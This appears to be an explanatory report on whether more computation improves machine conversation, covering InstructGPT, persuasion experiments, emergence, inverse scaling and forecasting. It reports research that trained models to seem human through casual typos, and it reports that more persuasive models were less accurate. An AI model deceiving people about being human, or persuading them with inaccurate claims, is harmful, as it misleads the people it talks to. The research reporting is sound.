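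On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, in its strongest setting, scores 2.65. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure. If that estimate is right, the larger of the two gains came without an increase in training compute. In its strongest setting, however, GPT-5 uses extra computation to reason at length before it answers. The benchmarks cover subjects such as maths and coding rather than open conversation, and in the Turing tests GPT-5 has not yet done better than GPT-4.5.

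### Post-training instead of size

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They used post-training, which is further training on examples and ratings. About 40 contractors supplied most of the examples and ratings. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers to about 13,000 requests. Then people ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 requests, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained InstructGPT to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

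Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. If both models were trained on 300 billion tokens, GPT-3 took about 135 times as much computation to train. Post-training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, though it also took contractors' time.

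GPT-3 could often do better than its answers suggested. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. This was a sensible prediction, since a page with one assignment may well contain others, but it was useless to someone who wanted a story. Raters preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. That fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 first received a few examples of what to do, so a better prompt closed part of the gap without further training.

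Ouyang and colleagues concluded that post-training made the model more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. That seems right for their customers' requests in 2022. But 13,000 answers could not have taught an untrained network English, so post-training depended on what GPT-3 had already learned from 300 billion tokens. Only 8.4 per cent of the requests in a large sample were for chat, so the experiment is rather indirect evidence about conversation.

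*HAL* describes a more direct attempt to train models to seem human. The researchers took transcripts of 557 games from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests and had GPT-5 explain which partner seemed human and why. They reduced its reasons to 16 traits and weighted each by how well it separated people from machines. Brief, casual replies got by far the highest weight, followed by small typos and uneven punctuation. Natural, idiomatic phrasing got a negative weight. They then trained seven open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, to prefer conversations with higher scores. Training all seven took about 48 hours of graphics processor time in total.

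In a test of the 14-billion-parameter model, 69 people each played a doctor and chatted with pairs of simulated patients. The model scored 62 per cent for seeming the more human of the two, compared with 54 per cent for the same model before the new training and 34 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The eight-point gain is less certain than it looks, because only 108 of the 326 comparisons were between the two versions of the model. The lead over GPT-4o-mini is much clearer, but the model already had a lead before the new training.

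The training did not give small models the abilities of large ones. On a test of emotional intelligence called EQBench3, the model with 1 billion parameters scored 23 before the training and 27 after it. The one with 72 billion scored 63 both times. A model with 3 billion rose from 34 to 47, still below the 55 that the 14-billion-parameter model scored without the training. The models come from different families, so size is not the only difference between them. Still, working out how somebody feels seems to take a larger model, although typing briefly and carelessly is easy to teach.

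### GPT-4.5 as a test of size

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, in February 2025, less than two years after GPT-4. If the computation available for the same money grew by 55 per cent a year, cheaper hardware would have taken more than five years to supply ten times as much. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports three comparisons with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, in which testers preferred GPT-4.5 for 56.8, 63.2 and 57.0 per cent of queries. OpenAI's chief research officer gave higher figures in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, with 60 per cent for everyday use and nearly 70 per cent for knowledge work.

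Outsiders estimate that GPT-4.5 used five or six times as much training compute as GPT-4o, yet testers preferred it in only about six cases out of ten. The gain on facts was larger. On a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5 per cent correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o. Google's LaMDA had shown the same pattern at a much smaller scale, where increasing the model's size improved the factual accuracy of its replies more than how much sense they made.

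Even the modest preference for GPT-4.5 may not be due to its size, because OpenAI also changed the model's design and training methods and used data derived from smaller models to teach it natural conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4.5 replies to someone who has failed a test. It offers a few words of sympathy and asks whether the person wants to talk or would like a distraction, while the comparison reply is a numbered list of six suggestions. Many people would prefer the short reply, but *HAL*'s results suggest that a much smaller model could learn to write similar ones.

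In the Turing tests, the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. This effect was larger than any in OpenAI's comparisons, but the Turing tests measured whether the model seemed human, while OpenAI measured which answers people preferred.

### What makes a model persuasive?

Researchers have separated the effect of model size from other factors more clearly for persuasion than for any other conversational skill. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers measured how many points further their ratings moved than those of a control group.

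For models with identical post-training, ten times the training compute added 1.83 points. This makes it possible to express other improvements as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect:

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | about 80 times |
| Reward model choosing among 12 or more replies, open models | 2.32 | about 19 times |
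| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | about 18 times |
| Information about the user | 0.43 | less than twice |

The two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. The newer one was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference to how persuasive they were.

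The researchers concluded that further gains are more likely to come from post-training and prompts than from size. That forecast is reasonable, but the small gains from each increase in computing power had already added up. The models with identical post-training ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the largest had used about 5,000 times the training compute of the smallest. At 1.83 points for each tenfold increase, that difference amounts to nearly seven points, about twice the gain from the better GPT-4o.

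Some of what counts as post-training also takes a lot of computation. On its own, a model with 8 billion parameters was less persuasive than the older GPT-4o. The researchers made it as persuasive by generating at least twelve candidates for each reply and using a reward model to choose among them. This takes at least twelve times as much computation per reply, and the reward model was a version of GPT-4o.

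Larger models made more accurate claims when post-training was held constant, but more persuasive models were not always more accurate. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) ran the earlier experiments with single messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, they reported a gain of about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in a model's parameters. They expected little further gain from size, because the largest models already wrote coherently and stayed on topic every time.

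*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues and had each spent about eight hours on paid preparation. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with a control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

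Most of the lead over the debaters came from how much the models wrote. A typical AI reply had 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, but more accurate claims were no more persuasive than less accurate ones.

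Extra speed did not improve ELIZA's replies, but a language model can use it to say more. The experiment limited speed and reply length together, so it does not show how much either would matter alone. Still, people would not wait eight minutes for each reply, so for this kind of conversation fast hardware matters when the model is generating replies as well as during training.

When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

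People also found the limited AI more humanlike than the unlimited one. Long replies full of facts are more persuasive but seem less human than short, careless ones, so training a model to persuade may make it worse at passing for human, and vice versa. The share of improvement due to computing power therefore depends on the kind of conversation.

### Sufficient, necessary or predictive?

The persuasion experiments are the best support so far for the modest version of the claim that computing power is sufficient, which is that some known method turns extra computation into better conversation. The researchers held post-training fixed, and models with more training compute did better across a range of more than three orders of magnitude. Many of the larger models were also trained on more text, so the gain came from computation and data together. The InstructGPT results are enough to refute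 the stronger version, that computation alone is sufficient. GPT-3 had over a hundred times the training compute of the small InstructGPT model, yet it responded to a request for a story with more requests.

Small models provide the most useful evidence that computing power is necessary. Training the smallest InstructGPT would have taken a machine with Deep Blue's power about 25 years, and nobody has shown that the model could hold a good open conversation. Training the 8-billion-parameter model from the persuasion experiments would have taken the same machine nearly 8,000 years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the known improvements in methods add up to less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs, so today's methods would not have produced fluent conversation on the computers of the 1990s. This evidence supports the claim for existing methods, but not for every possible method.

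The claim that computing power predicts how well machines converse has the least support. Training compute predicts persuasiveness when researchers give every model the same post-training, but companies post-train their models differently, and among those models compute hardly predicts it. Chip prices are an even worse guide. A 2012 forecast based on a 55 per cent annual improvement in hardware would have predicted that training compute would grow about 120-fold by 2023, but it grew about ten-million-fold.

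## How can one tell in advance whether a task will improve with more computation?

Training compute predicted how persuasive a model was only when every model had the same post-training. Forecasts about other tasks also need to assume a fixed method of using computation, because the effect of extra computation depends on that method.

### A task needs a method

ELIZA and Meena both held open conversations. A faster computer did not improve ELIZA's replies, while more training made Meena's more sensible. Whether a task scales, meaning that it improves with more computation, therefore depends partly on the method used. One cannot say whether conversation scales without specifying the method.

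If one method improves steadily as it gets more computation, the task can improve with computation. A method's failure to improve is evidence only against that method, so anyone who predicts that more computation will never help with a task needs an argument that also covers methods nobody has invented yet.

Sceptics can fairly complain that this makes the optimists impossible to refute, since a better method may always turn up. The claim that some method will eventually work is about as useful for forecasting as Pinker's remark about pixie dust. To make a forecast that can fail, the forecaster has to name the method, the range of computation and the measure of success. Someone might predict, for instance, that training a transformer with ten times as much computation, on the same kind of text and with the same post-training, will raise its share of sensible replies by at least two percentage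 points.

### What a forecaster can check

The most direct check is to run the same method with several amounts of computation, keeping everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. Three runs using 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent of the planned computation add little more than 1 per cent to the total. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple formulas under controlled conditions, but post-training can shift scores substantially even when the computation used before it stays the same. Comparing products from different companies is therefore a poor substitute. The test also needs enough questions. If two models each answer 1,000 different questions and get about half of them right, luck alone can easily put their scores four percentage points apart.

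A forecaster should also check whether the task has a large supply of training examples or a way to score results automatically, because extra computation needs one or the other. Chess programs get both from the rules of the game, and language models get their examples from text that people have already written. If a task has neither, people have to supply examples or ratings by hand, and a faster computer is idle most of the time while they work.

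The measure must register partial success. Otherwise a method can make steady progress while its score stays at zero.

Finally, the trend has to hold outside the range that the forecaster used to find it. A formula with several adjustable constants will fit a handful of points quite well even if the trend later fails. A better test is to fit the formula to the smaller runs and see how closely it predicts the largest. Even then, a formula that works for a tenfold increase may not work for a thousandfold one. For example, a forecaster who assumed that Stockfish would improve as much over six more doublings as it had over the previous six would have overestimated the improvement about fourfold.

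### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Typically, models of several sizes do no better than guessing, and then a larger one does much better. If this is common, small trial runs are of little use for forecasting.

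Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump can come from the choice of measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that all-or-nothing measures can show a sharp jump while the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens improve smoothly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) illustrates this with a measure of the form x^n.

Suppose that a task calls for a 20-word answer and the test counts only answers with every word right. If a model gets each word right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in training compute halves the share of wrong words:

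| Training compute | Words right (p) | Whole answers right (p^20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% |

Progress on single words slows from the start, but anyone who looked only at whole answers would see two models that performed very poorly, then one that seemed to have gained a new ability.

A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a task will not improve with more computation. If a model gets none of 100 such answers right, its true success rate is probably below 3 per cent, which is compatible with any value of p up to about 84 per cent. On the same assumptions, a model with p at 84 per cent would get 44 per cent of whole answers right after two more tenfold increases in computation.

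*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) argues that smooth measures can mislead too. Schaeffer and colleagues had used one such measure, the Brier score. For a multiple-choice question, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first one scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model's probabilities depend on the question.

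Du and colleagues found that, even with continuous measures, some abilities appeared only once a model's loss fell below a certain level. They proposed defining emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reasonably concludes that how a measure relates to mastery of the task matters, as well as its mathematical form.

So a forecaster wants a measure that gives partial credit, but only for something the task requires. Meena's raters judged every reply, and giving good replies is close to what a conversation requires. A judge in a Turing test gives one verdict at the end, so a program may get no credit for nineteen good replies if the twentieth reveals that it is a machine.

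### Tasks on which larger models do worse

A score can also move in the wrong direction. McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest with prizes for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. They collected 11 sets of such tasks and identified four likely causes:

- The model repeats a memorised phrase instead of following the instructions. Asked to end a proverb with an unusual word, for example, it may print the usual one.
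- It imitates an undesirable pattern in its training text.
- The task contains an easier task, and the model does that one instead.
- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. If every sensible bet in the examples happened to win, the model may conclude that any winning bet was sensible.

A larger model can be better at each of these mistakes, because it has memorised more and picks up patterns more readily.

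Extrapolating these declines to larger models would have given wrong forecasts for most of the tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports tests of the same 11 tasks on larger models. On six of them, performance fell with model size at first and then rose. When the prompt included one worked example, the performance curves for all the tasks that had shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat.

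Some inverse scaling remains. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 problems from standard benchmarks, between 3.9 and 11.3 per cent of each benchmark, on which larger models did worse. The paper describes the effect as very large, but it measured the effect on problems selected for showing it, which exaggerates the result. The pattern recurred in four families of models, so it is unlikely to be entirely due to chance. "More computation" can also mean letting a model reason for longer before it answers, so a forecaster has to specify which kind of computation is supposed to help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

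### How well do forecasts of task scores work?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss quite accurately, but forecasting its score on a particular task is harder. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists the main approaches. Owen (2024) fitted accuracy directly to training compute. Others first predict the loss and then use it to predict the score.

Predicting a task's improvement from smaller models has had mixed results. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues (2025) that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. The others may still improve a good deal, but along a curve that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models. A forecaster who has only a neat curve for one task should therefore expect to be wrong fairly often.

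*Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a more encouraging result, by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025). Models trained on the same data had similar abilities when their loss was the same, even if they differed in size or design. This fits the close link between perplexity and ratings among versions of Meena, which all learned from the same conversations. A forecast based on loss may still fail when developers change the training text, as they often do.

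*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to improve on simple curves by training a neural network on records of past training runs to predict how accuracy will develop. The network's predictions on 66 tasks were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. It also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. Because it needs accuracy measurements from earlier in a run, it is better suited to forecasting the rest of that run than to predicting whether an untried task will ever improve.

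*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) is about tasks on which small models score almost nothing. The researchers gave models varying amounts of help with each question and measured how accuracy depended on the amount of help and the size of the model. They could then estimate how a larger model would score with no help. A curve fitted only to the same models' unaided scores predicted too high a score. Hints give forecasters something to measure when the unaided score is near zero, as counting correct words does in the 20-word example.

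### Levesque's pronouns

Some forecasters have argued that a language task would resist a whole class of methods. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed one such task in 2011, partly because chatbots could do well in Turing tests by joking and changing the subject. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern developed the idea the following year in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

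A typical question begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The test includes only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the first noun, or relies on any other clue the two sentences share, will be right half the time.

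Levesque and colleagues concluded that "having access to a large corpus of English text would likely not help much". They thought a program would need common-sense knowledge about sizes, motives and so on, and that the most likely way to provide it was for people to write it in a formal language. But they said that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

For several years they seemed to be right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six programs in a 2016 contest scored 58 per cent on 60 questions similar to Levesque's, which a program could plausibly get by guessing. In 2018, programs based on an early transformer still did no better than always giving the most common answer. In May 2019 Kocijan's team reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 questions, and by November another team had reached 90.1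 per cent. Both teams had further trained a language model on similar questions. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent without that training.

The premise about text failed. Levesque and colleagues had good reasons to think that counting which words occur together would not work, and they checked some of their questions by comparing numbers of Google results. But they assumed that the limits of word counts applied to learning from text in general. A transformer also learns from text, but it can use the whole sentence. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, now describe the original measure of frequency as much too simple.

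Flaws in the test explain some of the success. Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273 questions. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent, so these associations cannot explain a score of 90 per cent. It is harder to rule out that the models saw the questions in training, because many had been online since about 2011 and language models train on web pages. Davis wrote 60 more questions in 2015 and never published them, so a score on those would be much better evidence.

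Levesque and colleagues had also assumed that a program able to answer such questions would have to do something like thinking. Davis wrote in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2015) that if statistical techniques were enough for these pronouns, he would be ready to believe they were enough for "intelligence generally", but he considered that extremely unlikely. After statistical techniques turned out to be enough for the pronouns, he and his colleagues concluded that the questions had been a poor test of common sense. They had grounds for this, since the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that people would find clever techniques for this one kind of question. Still, a forecaster who took Davis's 2015 statement literally would have been better prepared for the language models of the 2020s than one who accepted the later explanation.

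### Landgrebe and Smith on dialogue

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Jobst Landgrebe, then at the German company Cognotekt, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that it is mathematically impossible to build a machine that masters human dialogue in full generality. They called it "magical thinking" to expect this ability to emerge once storage and computing power reach some threshold.

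They gave three main reasons:

1. Dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known kind of mathematical model. It lacks the Markov property, for example, under which the next state of a process depends only on the present one. People can suddenly return to something from much earlier.
2. Human conversation varies so much that nobody could ever collect enough of it to train a machine.
3. Much of what people mean is implicit, so recordings of what they say do not contain the interpretations that a machine would have to learn.

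They added that a program could not learn conversation by trial and error, as programs had learned Go, because a machine could not score a conversation.

The objection about the Markov property does not apply to a model that reads the whole conversation before each reply, because its present state includes everything said so far. Meena gave sensible replies to new remarks after training on only a tiny fraction of what people might say, which contradicts the second reason's assumption that a machine has to see examples of nearly all of it. Text is full of people's replies to one another, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves noted that a reply gives indirect evidence of how the person understood the previous remark, which partly answers their third reason.

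The claim about scoring failed most clearly. Within three years, OpenAI was using a reward model to score InstructGPT's replies automatically.

Landgrebe and Smith had also written that most people would quickly notice that a machine was not a normal conversation partner. In the fifteen-minute Turing tests, judges could not reliably tell GPT-5 from a person. This does not refute the claim about dialogue in general, since short small talk is only a small part of what people do with language. But all three of their reasons also apply to short open conversations, where the topic is just as unrestricted. If those reasons did not prevent success there, further argument is needed to show that they prevent it in longer conversations.

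Landgrebe and Smith also cited evidence about language models, noting that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, had correctly answered only 4.1 per cent of the questions in one test. One model's score does not show whether scores rise with model size, so it was little help in forecasting how well GPT-3 would do.

Landgrebe and Smith still hold their position in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), and stress that their argument does not depend on hardware speed. Computers run mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as a person in a social environment. They now rely most on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

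Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins as often as he loses, which multiplies his money by 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about half a per cent of his left. Landgrebe and Smith argue that conversation is non-ergodic in a far more complicated way, so good performance on past data does not guarantee good performance later.

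The gamble also shows why a program can still learn some non-ergodic processes. After seeing a few hundred rounds, it could work out the two multipliers and calculate both the average result and what happens to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. Their argument depends almost entirely on that extra premise, and the success of language models in short conversations suggests that talk has more usable regularity than they allow. The absence of a guarantee does not show that the task is impossible, since people have no guarantee either that their experience will prepare them for the next conversation. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond to such situations without preparation, but they do not identify what allows a brain to do this and prevents any machine from doing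 it.

They usefully concede in their paper that flaws in benchmarks do not prove their thesis. They also make a falsifiable prediction, that tests with fresh, held-out material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words absent from their training text. Taken literally, this is already wrong, because nearly every conversation of more than a few messages is such a sequence. If they mean situations sufficiently unlike anything in the training text, the prediction is still open, but nobody can test it until someone specifies how unlike they must be.

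### Applying the checks to past cases

A forecaster could have applied the same checks to earlier tasks using only what people knew at the time:

| Task and method | Did more computation help? | Examples or automatic scoring in bulk? | Did the measure register partial success? | Did the trend hold further out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess by search, 1985 | Yes, in tests of Belle | Yes | Yes, through ratings | Gains were shrinking above 2,000 points |
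| Chatbots with templates, 1995 | No | No | Hardly, only a few judges' rankings | There was no trend to extend |
| Speech recognition by the conventional method, 2005 | Less than before | Yes | Yes, through word errors | Doubtful |
| Short conversations with neural language models, 2020 | Yes, in tests of Meena | Yes | Yes, for each reply | Unknown |

For chess, the right forecast in 1985 was that faster computers would keep making programs stronger. It was much less certain when a program would beat the world champion, because the gain from each extra level of search was shrinking. Someone who extrapolated from the gains of weaker programs would have predicted a date that was too early.

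A forecaster who said in 1995 that faster computers would not improve template chatbots would also have been right. But the evidence did not support concluding that machines would never converse well, because speech researchers were already using word statistics that improved with more text. A forecaster applying the checks would have found that word prediction could use more computation, but would not have learned that it had much to do with conversation.

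A task is a good candidate for sudden improvement if there is plenty of data to train on and errors are easy to count, because a team with a better method can then train it and show that it works almost at once. Speech recognition met both conditions in 2005. Gains from the conventional method were shrinking, and a forecast that it would not match human transcribers would have been correct, but a forecast that no method would match them would have been badly wrong within about ten years. Winograd schemas were in much the same position in 2016, with plenty of text to learn from and answers that a computer could mark.

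Meena's results in 2020 justified a forecast that short conversations would improve as models' loss fell. Conversations did improve, but the forecast would have overestimated the effect of lower loss alone, because LaMDA and InstructGPT gained so much from post-training.

These successes are less impressive than they look, because anyone who draws up a list of checks after seeing how chess, speech and chatbots turned out will naturally choose checks that fit. It would be fairer to test the list on a task whose outcome is still unknown.

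### Conversations lasting hours or weeks

The Turing tests stop at fifteen minutes, so their trend is limited evidence of whether more computation would improve a month-long conversation with one partner. In the closest evidence available, larger models handled requests that came in pieces no better than smaller ones did. That is discouraging, but following a request is only part of a long conversation. A proper test would apply one method at three or more computing budgets, keep the post-training and the system for storing old messages the same, and measure each version over many hours of conversation.

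Ratings are a serious bottleneck. LaMDA's developers collected judgements on 6,400 conversations for quality alone. At five minutes each, that many conversations would take about 530 hours. At an hour a day for a week each, they would take nearly 45,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Long conversations are also recorded less often, because people mostly have them in private.

Developers can avoid some of this by scoring parts of the task automatically. A program can check whether a model still produces the name of the user's sister after 500 messages, or whether it contradicts a reply it gave on Monday. Simulated users can supply the other side of the conversation. But a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous replies from two models.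 Some companies privately tested many versions there and published only the best score. Similarly, a model tuned to recall a sister's name might be no better at detecting that the user no longer wants to talk about her.

The measure has to give partial credit, since even a low failure rate can ruin nearly every long conversation. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 replies, a single serious mistake spoils it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets 99 per cent of replies right would complete about one conversation in 23,000 without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent it would complete 37 per cent of them, and at 99.99 per cent about 90 per cent. Someone who counted only perfect conversations would see almost no successes and then an apparent breakthrough. Counting mistakes per 1,000 replies would show a fall from 10 to 1 to 0.1. In real conversations people can point out a mistake and carry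 on, so the measure should also record whether the model recovers.

On these grounds, consistency and memory for facts are the parts of long conversation most likely to improve with more computation, because a computer can generate the tests and mark the answers. It is much harder to forecast whether more computation will make a model better company over a month. Researchers could start with the method of *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reminding models of varying amounts of the earlier conversation and checking whether larger models need less reminding.
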